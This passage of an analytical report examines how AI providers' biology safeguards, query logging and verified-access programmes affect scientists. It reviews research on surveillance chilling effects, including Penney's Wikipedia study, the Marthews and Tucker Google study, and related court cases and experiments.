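Another way to estimate how much the stricter safeguards hinder scientists is to compare the same model with and without them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Fable 5.2, which has the stricter safeguards, scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A loss of less than one percentage point is small for scientists in general, but the average could hide a much larger loss in virology. In its tests of the earlier Fable 5.1, Anthropic let Opus 5 complete most of the biology tasks that the safeguards had blocked, so a blocked request did not necessarily lower the score.

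#### Blocked answers and logged questions

All of these figures count blocked or redirected answers, and none measures logging, which affects what other people can later learn about the virologist's work. She can see when a weaker model has taken over, and she can complain or try another tool, but she normally can't tell when the provider stores her question or a reviewer opens it.

The August change gave some people better answers, but Anthropic stores their questions under the same terms as before. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether a fallback counts as a flag that extends storage or gives a reviewer access. If it does, the improved classifier also reduced the number of harmless conversations that Anthropic keeps for longer; otherwise, the change did little or nothing for confidentiality.

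### Checking who is asking

Better classifiers can't fully solve the problem, because some questions are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A user can say she is a vaccine researcher, but an impostor could make the same claim. Verified access is meant to address this by checking something outside the conversation, such as an identity document or a university post.

Wybitul proposes a way to do this in a chatbot. Experts would help the provider sort sensitive answers into categories, and each category would require a particular credential. For moderate risks, the provider could use a commercial identity check, which costs less than $2 per user. For high risks, it might ask for official certification to handle dangerous pathogens. The provider would normally refuse users without the right credential, but would tell them which one they needed.

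The strongest argument for checking credentials is that a provider could do it only where it would otherwise refuse to answer. Legitimate users could then accept the refusal, as they do now, or complete the check and get the answer, so nobody would receive less help than before.

In Wybitul's design, identity checks for moderate risks mainly create an audit trail for investigators and deter misuse. When the software is unsure how to classify an answer, it may let the model respond but log the exchange in more detail. Wybitul acknowledges that linking users' real identities to their requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect privacy.

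Wybitul also estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That is a small burden for the provider's users as a whole, but it would fall mostly on microbiologists and people in related fields. The proposal is a conceptual framework that Wybitul did not test on users.

### Managed access to biological design tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by NTI, applies a similar idea to biological design tools. It draws on interviews with developers, funders and other experts, and on a later workshop. The framework sorts tools into four risk levels. Developers would release only the lowest-risk tools openly, and users of the others would have to pass some test of legitimacy.

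Carter and Butchello suggest that developers can apply less stringent checks to scientists who use a model through an API, because they keep control of the model and can monitor these users. A scientist who instead downloads the model's code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run it without oversight and remove any built-in safeguards.

This could help scientists who lack a well-known employer, and Carter and Butchello want the criteria to accommodate legitimate users in diverse circumstances. But people with weaker credentials would have to accept more monitoring to get access. A researcher at a famous institute might qualify to download a tool and keep her sequences private, while an equally honest researcher elsewhere would have to send hers to the developer.

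Google DeepMind offers two kinds of access to its protein model AlphaFold 3. According to Carter and Butchello, anyone can use a hosted version, but people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. Those academics can verify their identity once instead of repeatedly exposing their data. The virologist works for a company, so she would not qualify on that basis, even though her altered protein may be worth more to a competitor than most academic sequences.

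### Current programmes for life scientists

OpenAI's main programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the models left preview on 11 September 2026 and became available worldwide to eligible organisations. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, "Discovery" for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and "Research" for frontier biology. An organisation needs additional approval to move from Discovery to Research, but OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly. A user who passes more checks can therefore face less monitoring, as in NTI's framework.

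The checks collect a good deal of information. During the preview, OpenAI told applicants on its *Request access* form they would have to pass a government ID check and provide basic business information. Organisations now go through verification and describe their research and their intended use of the model.

A separate programme gives vetted organisations fuller biology answers from OpenAI's general models. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who monitors their use of the programme. They must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI may ask for more documents at any point and can suspend access at its discretion.

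These terms also involve the employer in the monitoring. At a small vaccine company, the named person might be the virologist's manager or someone at the next bench. The company would also have to cover certain legal claims by third parties if someone used its access in breach of the terms. A large drug company can handle these duties much more easily.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. In September, Anthropic's Mythos model was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

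#### Who is left out

OpenAI's biology programmes approve organisations, so an independent scientist has no obvious way to get access. Its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at US universities. A laboratory in another country would have to apply through an institutional agreement, if its university has one. Wybitul notes a similar problem with official certificates, which are not available everywhere, and suggests that providers could manually approve some researchers in the meantime.

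Providers can verify individuals in other fields. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is open to security professionals on its paid personal plans, but not on the free plan. Biology may justify greater caution because an error could kill more people, but this caution leaves some legitimate biologists with fewer options than security researchers have.

#### Whether verification reduces logging

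So far, verified access mainly changes which answers a scientist can get. Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not automatically include zero data retention (ZDR). Customers usually get ZDR through the API, which OpenAI's academic plan excludes. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic names only customers in its cyber programme as eligible for a temporary exemption from the 30-day retention rule. A drug company with ZDR might therefore have to let its queries be stored to use Mythos for biology.

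In July 2026, Anthropic told applicants to the cyber programme that they had to enable data retention, if necessary in a separate workspace. A security company that had deliberately avoided data storage would have had to accept some in return for fewer blocked requests.

Verification could still reduce exposure indirectly. In the earlier example, 2,000 people who worked on dangerous microbes received 500 of the 1,000 false flags. If verification removed all 500, reviewers would have no reason to open those scientists' conversations, and each scientist's chance of a false flag would fall from one in four to almost zero. The share of flags that were correct would rise only from 0.9% to 1.8%, because the other 500 false flags would remain. Whether real programmes achieve a similar reduction depends on how often they flag verified users, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports on its programme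 pages.

Providers also have a reason to keep monitoring people they have approved, because a scientist with a genuine post and a clean record can still misuse a model or have her login stolen. In an earlier special access programme for life science research, OpenAI allowed approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but said it would "continue to monitor closely for potential abuse".

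## Why being recorded might deter legitimate questions

Legal scholars and social scientists have several explanations for why people avoid lawful activity when someone may be watching, and these explanations imply different remedies.

### Fear of a mistaken accusation

The standard explanation comes from the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer. His *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) treated chilling as a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. Laws are imprecise and courts make mistakes, so someone who is sure her conduct is lawful still has to consider that a court might disagree. Defending herself would be expensive even if she won, so she stays further from the legal boundary than the law requires. Schauer distinguished this from "benign deterrence", in which a law discourages the conduct it targets.

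When a scientist uses an AI tool, the provider, rather than a court, judges whether a query breaks the rules. The virologist cannot look up the providers' exact criteria, and she could lose her account because of a mistake. Under Schauer's theory, she would hold back more if the rules were vaguer, mistakes more common or penalties heavier.

### Doing what an observer would expect

In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) argues that most people do not make this calculation. He cites research on criminal law, which found that people often don't know the rules and that the threat of punishment has little effect on what they do. In his view, people who feel watched or uncertain do what they think others would do or approve of.

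One of Penney's main examples is a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People in a dark room estimated how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but an optical illusion made it seem to move. Their answers varied widely when they were alone and converged when they answered aloud in groups of three. When they later repeated the task alone, they kept to the group's answer. Penney infers that uncertainty makes people look to others for guidance, and that they can come to accept the resulting view as their own.

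Penney therefore expects observation to have some chilling effect even if the rules are perfectly clear. He expects a general law to chill people least, surveillance more, and a threat addressed to one person most. In the introduction to his later book, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, he adds that these pressures accumulate, so someone who faces surveillance, unclear rules and a personal threat will hold back more than someone who faces only one.

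The research on criminal law may not apply well to scientists. A company that depends on an AI tool has good reason to read its terms, and its staff may know them better than most people know the criminal code. Penney's theory is also hard to test, because he argues that conformity can produce silence in one group and more extreme speech in another. In a laboratory where everyone pastes data into a chatbot, conformity might encourage the virologist to ask. To predict what she would do, a researcher would first have to find out what the virologist's colleagues expected.

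### Ideas that are not ready to share

Neil Richards, a privacy scholar whose work Penney draws on, focuses on an earlier stage of thinking. He uses "intellectual privacy" to mean the protection of records of what people read, think and discuss in private. He argues that people need to try out ideas away from unwanted observers before they have anything worth saying in public. The virologist might suggest four bad explanations for her virus's poor growth before she reaches a good one, and she may not want a stranger to read the bad ones, even if the stranger could never punish her or steal the invention.

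On this theory, logging does the most damage at the start of a project, when questions are tentative, whereas the commercial risk is greatest later, when the log contains a working invention. Richards acknowledged that it would sometimes be hard to decide whether a chill on intellectual privacy was substantial. Scientists routinely show unfinished work to colleagues, so the harm may depend mostly on whether they can choose who sees it.

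### Repeated reminders

Büchi, Festic and Latzer open *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* with a graduate student who wanted to comment on Twitter about a US visa policy but kept quiet for fear of hurting an upcoming visa renewal. They use "dataveillance" to mean the automated, continuous and unspecific collection, retention and analysis of the traces people leave online. In their model, when something makes a person more aware of this collection, she thinks a bad outcome is more likely, takes a less favourable view of the online activity, and becomes less inclined to do it.

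Their model also describes change over time. A data scandal causes a sudden drop in uninhibited communication, most of which soon recovers. If a little is lost each time, the long-term level is:

new level = original level − sum of the unrecovered losses

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI tool 100 sensitive questions a month. Each news story about logging cuts this by 20, but the number later recovers by 18, so each story causes a lasting loss of two. After five stories, the laboratory asks 90 questions a month. The number falls further if another story appears before the laboratory has recovered from the last one. Büchi and colleagues based this idea of incomplete recovery loosely on research into emotion and learning, so it is a hypothesis rather than a finding. They also think good regulation could reverse the decline.

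### Where the predictions differ

The table applies each theory to changes that could affect an AI tool's users.

| Change | Fear of punishment | Conformity | Intellectual privacy | Repeated reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider publishes exact rules | Helps a lot if the rules clear her work | Helps somewhat, but she still feels watched | Helps little | Helps if she expects fewer bad outcomes |
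| Her colleagues use the tool openly | Helps only as a sign that flags are rare | Helps a lot | Helps little | Helps if it makes harm seem less likely |
| Software checks the logs and no person reads them | Helps little if the software can still ban her | Helps if she no longer feels watched | Helps a lot | Helps if she expects fewer bad outcomes |
| A year passes without news about logging | Changes little | Helps somewhat | Changes little | Restores most of the lost questions |

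A provider could test some of these predictions by publishing exact rules and changing nothing else. If virologists who were clearly within the rules still asked no more questions than before, fear of being wrongly accused would be a poor explanation for why they hold back.

### A decision rule for one question

A simple rule shows how these considerations might affect a single question. The virologist asks the AI tool if:

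A > (p × C) + (q × V)

- A is the tool's advantage over her next-best source.
- p is the chance that the question raises a flag, and C is what a flag would cost her.
- q is the chance that the log leaks, and V is the value of the secret she would lose.

Both chances are her own estimates, so a rumour can change her decision even if the provider has changed nothing.

Suppose a scientist wants to paste her measurements into an AI tool and ask why her virus grows poorly. The tool would save her a day of reading, worth $400. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the query will be flagged, which would cost her $10,000 in lost access and time, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a leak that would destroy an invention worth $20 million. The expected costs are $100 for the flag and $200 for the leak. The total of $300 is less than the $400 she would save, so she asks.

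Then she hears that the provider has suspended another virologist, and she raises her estimate of the chance of being flagged to 5%. Her expected cost rises to $700, so she doesn't ask. The next table shows what the provider could do about this. All of the figures are invented.

| Provider's change | Effect on her estimates | Flag | Leak | Total | Does she ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $500 | $200 | $700 | No |
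| Shorter retention | Halves the chance of a leak | $500 | $100 | $600 | No |
| No human review | Cuts the cost of a flag to $6,000 and the chance of a leak by a quarter | $300 | $150 | $450 | No |
| Clearer rules that permit her work | Cut the chance of a flag to 1% | $100 | $200 | $300 | Yes |
| Clearer rules that restrict her work | Raise the chance of a flag to 10% | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 | No |

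Shorter retention does little here because software checks the question as soon as she sends it. If the invention were worth $100 million, the leak would become the larger cost and retention would matter more. Ending human review could also backfire, because a mistaken flag would harm her more if nobody could overturn it.

Penney would object that few people reason like this. Part of his theory fits if the decision rule includes a cost for the discomfort of being observed, which the scientist bears even if nothing goes wrong. Richards's concern about unfinished ideas fits in the same way. With clearer rules that permit her work, her other costs total $300, so discomfort worth more than $100 would still stop her.

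The rule also leaves out effects on other people. If her question would speed up a vaccine, the public could lose far more than the $400 she gives up. She also doesn't count the public's benefit if logging helps stop an attack.

### Dropped, vaguer and displaced questions

If the virologist should not ask the tool under the rule, she will usually turn to her next-best source instead. A is the tool's advantage over that source, so in the example switching costs her at most $400. She drops the question only if no other source is worth the trouble, and then she loses the whole value of the answer.

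Research on chilling effects does not always distinguish between people who give up a search and people who switch to another tool. For example, *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, includes a study of people moving to the search engine DuckDuckGo in its overview of chilling research. Those people were still searching, so they may have lost very little.

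She could also ask a vaguer question. Helen Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, argues that people who fear government punishment often speak less or express themselves differently. The virologist might leave out her measurements and ask only why weakened viruses sometimes grow poorly. Suppose the answer is then worth $250 to her instead of $400, but the question reveals nothing secret. At the original 1% chance of a flag, she gains $400 − $300 = $100 from the full question and $250 − $100 = $150 from the vague one, so she asks the vague one even though the full one was worth asking. A provider counting her questions would see no change, but she would get worse advice. The missing context might also make it harder for a reviewer to see that her work was legitimate.

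Providers want the rule to stop people who are planning an attack. The imaginary software in the earlier example flagged 90% of misusers and 0.1% of everyone else, so a misuser's expected harm from being flagged would be 900 times a legitimate user's, even if a flag harmed both equally. But this difference deters the right people only if they know roughly how accurate the software is. Otherwise, cautious scientists may overestimate their risk and reckless attackers may ignore theirs. Attackers can also switch to a less monitored tool, in which case the rule hasn't prevented the misuse.

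A fall in sensitive questions could therefore be good or bad news, and the provider's logs alone would not show which.

### Doubts about chilling effects

Some scholars doubt that anyone can establish how large these effects are. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) collects their objections, including Schauer's own admission that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Another legal scholar, Leslie Kendrick, called the empirical basis "flimsy". Daniel Solove, who applied Schauer's ideas to surveillance, argued that people who say surveillance has silenced them usually can't prove what they would otherwise have said, but if courts believe all of them, anyone can make the claim. Others expect the effects to fade as people get used to surveillance.

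Researchers have measured drops in reading and searching after news of surveillance, but Daoust Braun et al. (2026) note that the effects tend to be small. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* reports that the US government told its privacy oversight board it had no reliable way to assess whether one of its surveillance programmes had chilled speech.

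#### *Laird v. Tatum*

The US Supreme Court considered such a claim in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). The army had compiled files on political protesters, including the plaintiffs, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chilling effect*. The plaintiffs argued that the programme's existence discouraged them from exercising their rights. The Court held that a "subjective" chill was not enough for standing, the right to bring a case. They needed to show "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

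The Court used the same reasoning in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) when it ruled against lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls. The requirement keeps courts from having to judge every policy that makes someone uneasy. But it is a rule about who can sue, and is not evidence that surveillance leaves behaviour unchanged.

*Chill*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the Supreme Court has not been consistent. In *Meese v. Keene*, the Court let a film exhibitor sue over the label "political propaganda" because he had shown that it threatened his reputation and career. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of major donors. California had promised to keep the names secret, but the majority still thought the rule could deter donations.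 A similar promise might fail to reassure scientists whose AI queries are logged.

#### *Digital Rights Ireland*

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive had required phone and internet companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said, and to keep those records for six months to two years so that the authorities could investigate serious crime.

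The court struck the directive down. It held that retention interfered with privacy whether or not anyone was inconvenienced. Keeping and using the data without telling people was likely to make them feel under constant surveillance, the court reasoned, and retention might affect how they used phones and the internet. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found that the directive covered people with no link to crime, made no exception for professional secrecy and put too few limits on access.

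The American court decided whether particular people could sue. The European court decided whether a law was valid, so it did not need to find anyone who had stopped making calls. The European approach suits chilling effects better, because people who stay silent leave little evidence. But a court that accepts a plausible risk of chilling without measuring it may overestimate the harm.

By the European court's criteria, Anthropic's 30-day rule is better than the directive on retention length and possibly on access, since reviewers can normally see a conversation only after it is flagged. It is worse on content because the logs contain the whole conversation.

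### Governments and private companies

Neither judgment applies directly to an AI company that keeps logs voluntarily. Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as the result of governmental action, and *Digital Rights Ireland* was about legislation. The European case would be much more relevant if a government required AI companies to keep logs, because the directive also required private companies to store the data. Voluntary logging mainly raises questions of contract and data-protection law.

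The psychological theories apply more easily to companies. Büchi and colleagues include companies in their model, and *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance* (2024) applies the concept to businesses that track people's television viewing to personalise what they see. A scientist may also not distinguish sharply between a company and the state, since OpenAI may report a user to the police. Penney considers a chill caused by an unaccountable company harder to justify than one caused by a democratically enacted law.

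Unlike a state, a company cannot imprison anyone, and its customers can leave. Company logging should therefore lead more people to switch tools and fewer to drop their questions than state surveillance does. Switching helps the virologist only if another tool can answer her question about as well and its provider keeps less of what she types.

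## Reading and searching after surveillance was revealed

Although unasked questions leave no record, researchers can count how often millions of people look something up and check whether the number falls when those people learn that someone may be watching. They had an opportunity to do this after 6 June 2013, when newspapers began publishing classified documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft.

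The surveillance had been running for years, so the change that month was mainly in public knowledge. In a natural experiment like this one, an event outside researchers' control changes one factor at a known time, and they compare behaviour before and after it. By 2014, 87% of US adults had heard at least something about the monitoring, according to a survey that Penney cites.

### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

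Penney's 2016 study used monthly views of English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He found articles matching 48 terms in the terrorism category of a keyword list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The terms include "dirty bomb" and "biological weapon", but also "Nigeria", "pirates" and "recruitment". The articles had 81 million views in total over the 32 months.

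Penney did not assume that readers knew about the list, so he paid 415 internet users to rate each topic from 1 to 5 to check whether it would worry people. The average rating was only 1.95 for the likelihood of getting into trouble with the US government, and 2.62 for the likelihood that users would avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. "Biological weapon" scored 3.18 on avoidance.

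He analysed the views as an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views in month t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the event + error

- β₀ is the level at the start, and β₁ is the monthly trend before the event.
- "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the immediate jump.
- β₃ is the change in the monthly trend.

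A slow decline that began years earlier would lower the later average but would not produce a jump, so the method can rule out some explanations that a comparison of averages cannot. But it assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line if nothing had happened.

#### Where 20% and 30% come from

People quote Penney's result as a fall of about 20% or about 30%, and both figures are in his paper. The lower figure compares average monthly views before and after June 2013. The 48 articles together averaged about 2.78 million views a month before and 2.25 million after, which Penney gives as a fall of 19.5%, though the averages he prints work out at 19.0%. The higher figure is the immediate drop, β₂, estimated in his model at 995,085 views. That is about a third of May's total, and Penney describes it as over 30%.

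The Hamas article distorts these results. Fighting between Israel and Hamas pushed its views to 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, compared with an average of about 72,000 in the other months. Penney removed the article and refitted the model. The immediate fall in views shrank to just under 25%, but the trend now reversed, from a rise of 41,421 views a month before June 2013 to a fall of 26,092 a month afterwards.

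With the Hamas article included, the change in trend was not statistically significant. Penney's evidence for a lasting chill therefore depends on leaving out one article. Excluding it is reasonable, since a war explains the spikes, but he decided to do so after seeing the data.

#### Comparison articles

Overall views of English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% in June 2013, so fear of reading about terrorism can explain only part of the drop. To isolate that part, Penney narrowed his list to the 30 articles that people had rated most sensitive, and views of those fell by about 26%. He then looked at articles from other categories of the same government list, on topics that should not worry anyone.

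| Comparison | Fall in June 2013 | Gap from the sensitive articles |
|---|---|---|
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | 11 points |
| 23 articles on domestic security, such as border patrol | 19% | 7 points |
| 34 articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and airports | 2% | 24 points |

The estimated chill thus ranges from 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The smallest gap comes from the security articles, which probably attract the most similar readers. Penney calls their fall statistically insignificant in the text, but his results table marks it as significant (p = 0.010). Each of the two falls has a standard error of about seven points, so a seven-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

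Penney then corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to have similar figures. Views of the sensitive articles still fell by 25%, but views of the security articles no longer showed a significant change.

### Google searches in eleven countries

Penney adapted his design from a study of Google searches by Marthews and Tucker (2014), *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. Tucker saw many possible reasons to expect no effect, as she explained in a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

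The 2015 version of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* gives the fullest account. Marthews and Tucker collected weekly figures throughout 2013 for 282 search terms in the US and its ten largest trading partners, including China, Germany and Brazil. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, Google's most popular searches of the year, and a group of young professionals asked to suggest embarrassing topics. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how much trouble it might cause with the government, an employer, a relative or a friend.

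Searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting someone in trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the disclosures, while searches for the other terms rose slightly. The fall was larger in the US than elsewhere. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend also fell, but only outside the US.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Google publishes searches on a relative scale from 0 to 100, so nobody outside the company can tell how many searches disappeared. Penney quotes a 5% fall reported in another version of the paper. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistician's comment on the first version, described a small but definite change in the US and none in other countries. It called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration.

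#### How long the fall lasted

Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reported that searches returned to normal after a few months, but Penney's published paper says only that the duration is unclear. Marthews and Tucker's 2015 figures show no quick recovery, though their data stop at the end of 2013. For each extra point of government-trouble rating, US searches fell by 2.0 points on Google's scale when they used only the five weeks before and after the disclosures, and by 2.2 points when they used the whole year.

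Other evidence suggests a shorter effect. Penney describes research on Microsoft's Bing search engine and on Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities. In that research, people changed their privacy habits right after the disclosures, but the changes "faded quickly".

### Other explanations for the fall

#### Fading interest in the news

People may have been losing interest in terrorism already. In April 2013, seven weeks before the disclosures, two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon, and some of the reading that followed would have declined by June anyway. Penney's figures fit this explanation fairly well. His fitted line for the 30 sensitive articles nearly doubled, from about 446,000 views a month in January 2012 to about 855,000 in May 2013, then fell to roughly 460,000 by August 2014. Growth that fast might well have ended without Snowden's disclosures, although the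 bombing cannot explain a rise that began more than a year before it.

The Google study deals with this problem better. Its ten-week comparison begins more than two weeks after the bombing and still shows a fall in the US. Marthews and Tucker also repeated their analysis as if the disclosures had happened in June 2012 and found no effect, which makes a seasonal pattern unlikely. Penney's equation has no term for the time of year, and his later period contains two northern summers while his earlier one contains one.

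Another of their checks is weaker than it looks. They controlled for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country and week, and their main estimates did not change. But in any given country and week that number is the same for every search term, so it could not have explained why some terms fell more than others.

Interest in the surveillance story faded too. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* found that searches about the NSA soared after the leaks, then dropped to 19% of their peak, about twice their level before the leaks. If fear of the NSA was keeping readers away, some should have returned as they heard less about it. But Penney's downward trend continued, so either people stayed afraid after losing interest in the story or something else was reducing the views.

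#### Phones

Readers' shift to smartphones is one possible explanation for the drop in views. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* praised Penney's care but pointed out that he had counted only desktop views of the sensitive articles, while readers were gradually moving to phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole cover all platforms, so comparing the two could make a change of device look like a loss of readers. The security and infrastructure articles are a fairer comparison because he counted only their desktop views too.

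#### The choice of articles

If fear caused the fall in views, views of the most sensitive articles should have fallen furthest. Penney's results allow a rough test. Subtracting the 30 sensitive articles from the 47 in his second analysis leaves 17, mostly on subjects such as Iraq, Nigeria and nationalism. Views of these 17 fell by about 22% in June, compared with 26% for the sensitive articles. An extreme month for one of the 17, on ammonium nitrate, may exaggerate their fall, but the difference is still smaller than Penney's theory would suggest.

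The later trend fits his theory better. The monthly trend in views, measured as a percentage of May's views, worsened by about 4.5 percentage points for the sensitive articles and 1.4 for the rest. Marthews and Tucker's evidence is stronger on this point because their main estimate compares more sensitive terms with less sensitive ones.

#### Reading elsewhere

Neither study could follow people who looked up the same topic somewhere else. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, a more private search engine, had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google by the end of 2013. But sensitive searches are a small part of all searches, so even modest switching could explain some of the fall.

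Some people probably avoided sensitive topics after June 2013, and the Google study is better evidence of this than Penney's article. The article's online abstract calls his evidence "compelling", but the journal's abstract does not. "Suggestive" would be more accurate, especially for the claim of a lasting effect.

### From search engines to AI tools

Wikipedia readers do not need an account, and PRISM did not single them out. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 chapter by Marthews and Tucker, explains that sceptics expected such monitoring to have little effect because collecting everyone's data signals less interest in any one person than openly watching her does. An AI provider's logs fall between these two cases. They cover all users, but the virologist's log is linked to her name and payment details, and a flag would single her out. She might therefore be more cautious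 than a Wikipedia reader was in 2013.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. A provider has less power over people than a government does. Most Wikipedia readers also lost little by skipping an article about dirty bombs, but the virologist needs her answer to do her job. A strong reason to read can outweigh fear. The Hamas article had its busiest month more than a year after the disclosures, and Penney suggests that people's desire to follow the war overrode their worries, or that the war brought in readers who had never been worried.

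In the Google study, searches also fell more for terms that people rated as more likely to get them in trouble with an employer. This is some evidence that fear of an employer may matter, but people also gave many of the same terms high ratings for trouble with the government, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two fears.

The virologist's words might not have worried the public much either. On the five-point scale for trouble with the government, "vaccine" scored 1.20 and "virus" 1.40, both below the average of 1.55 for all terms. "Anthrax" scored 2.76. Marthews and Tucker's method would have classed "vaccine" and "virus" as terms that people had little reason to avoid. But the virologist types whole questions into an AI tool, and she knows that asking how to make a particular virus grow looks more suspicious than searching for the word "virus".

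Both studies also measured how people reacted to an unexpected revelation. AI providers disclose logging in their terms before anyone signs up, so some scientists may have been holding back questions since their first day of use. Comparing their questions before and after a news story would not detect this.

### Using the June 2026 rule as a test

Researchers could use Anthropic's 30-day retention rule to study a situation much closer to the virologist's. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026. It made a large difference to API customers who had zero data retention (ZDR), but little to those whose data Anthropic already kept for about a month. Comparing the two groups would largely cancel out the effects of holidays, news stories and anything else that affected both.

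Suppose that virology made up 2% of both groups' requests in May. In July, it made up 1.5% for customers who had lost ZDR and 1.9% for the others. The estimated effect of the rule would be:

(2.0 − 1.5) − (2.0 − 1.9) = 0.4 percentage points

That would be a fifth of the original share. Daily counts would also give researchers far more data points than Penney's 32 months.

The "before" figures would be hard to obtain because, under ZDR, Anthropic did not normally keep the text of May's questions, so it cannot sort them by subject now. It does keep safety classifier results for these customers, which might be enough to count the requests that looked like sensitive biology.

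Biologists had a second reason to avoid Fable 5, because its safeguards initially sent almost all their questions to a weaker model. To allow for this, researchers would need to count requests to all of Anthropic's models, including the older ones that customers could still use with ZDR. If virology questions fell on Fable 5 and rose by the same amount on the older models, scientists had switched models rather than stopped asking.

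In September, Anthropic began letting eligible customers use Fable with ZDR again, which allows a second test. If retention had been holding their scientists back, those scientists should then have asked more sensitive questions, with no similar rise among customers still under the rule. The groups would not be perfectly comparable, since Anthropic chose who was eligible.

Even a clear fall might come from companies restricting the model, as Microsoft did, rather than from individual scientists being more cautious. Researchers could measure individual behaviour better by counting sensitive questions per user only at companies that kept using the model. Anthropic holds most of the necessary data, so outsiders would need its cooperation.

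## Experiments and surveys on people who know they are monitored

The Wikipedia and Google figures count page views and searches, so they cannot show which people became more cautious or why. In an experiment, researchers can remind a randomly chosen group that someone may be watching, then compare its behaviour with that of people who were not reminded. Surveys are cheaper and can reach people in particular professions, but they rely on respondents to describe their own behaviour accurately.

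### Reminders of surveillance

In an experiment published in 2016, the communication scholar Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 US adults an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes on the Islamic State. She had randomly chosen 121 of them to read reminders that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. All the participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to comment on the post, share it, like it or write a post of their own.

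The reminders had no effect on average. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* explains that Stoycheff was studying the "spiral of silence", the theory that people are less likely to state political views they think most others reject. She did find, however, that among people who had read the reminders and considered surveillance justified, those who thought they were in the minority were less willing to speak.

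The experiment had too few participants to reliably detect an average fall of less than about one point, or to establish a combined effect of three factors with much confidence. Festic and colleagues summarise a later experiment by Stoycheff with 540 Americans, in which a cookie notice and a notice about content moderation both made people feel worse, but only the cookie notice had a chilling effect.

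#### Six weeks of news articles

Festic and colleagues ran their own, larger experiment. Over six weeks, 827 Swiss internet users received 19 short news articles on sensitive subjects such as online dating and health apps. Each article and its accompanying notification had a 70% chance of mentioning the collection of personal data. Otherwise, participants received a version on the same subject that didn't mention it. The researchers could therefore compare each person's reactions to the two kinds of article.

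After reading, participants could search for related information and paste in a link to what they found, or decline to search. Articles about data collection reduced the odds of searching by 13%, which would lower a 50% chance to about 47%. They also reduced the odds of answering a personal question by 23% and lowered participants' comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points on a five-point scale.

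Women, older people and people with less education were less comfortable searching and sharing opinions whichever article they read, but the articles did not consistently affect them more. A few people became more comfortable after reading about data collection.

The articles raised people's general sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, much less than the fall in their comfort with sharing opinions. Either the scale missed worries about particular subjects, or the articles differed in some other way that affected people's comfort. For instance, one control article was about a US abortion ban, while its counterpart was about women deleting period-tracking apps.

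The effects showed little sign of accumulating. People who happened to receive more data-collection articles were slightly less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. This is weak support for the theory of repeated reminders, although six weeks may be too short to test it.

#### When information does not deter people

In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) studied 500 mostly female Austrian students and found that teaching them about data collection or privacy protection had no significant effect on their behaviour. Students who learned facts about data collection experienced less chilling over time. A provider that explains its logging clearly may therefore not deter users.

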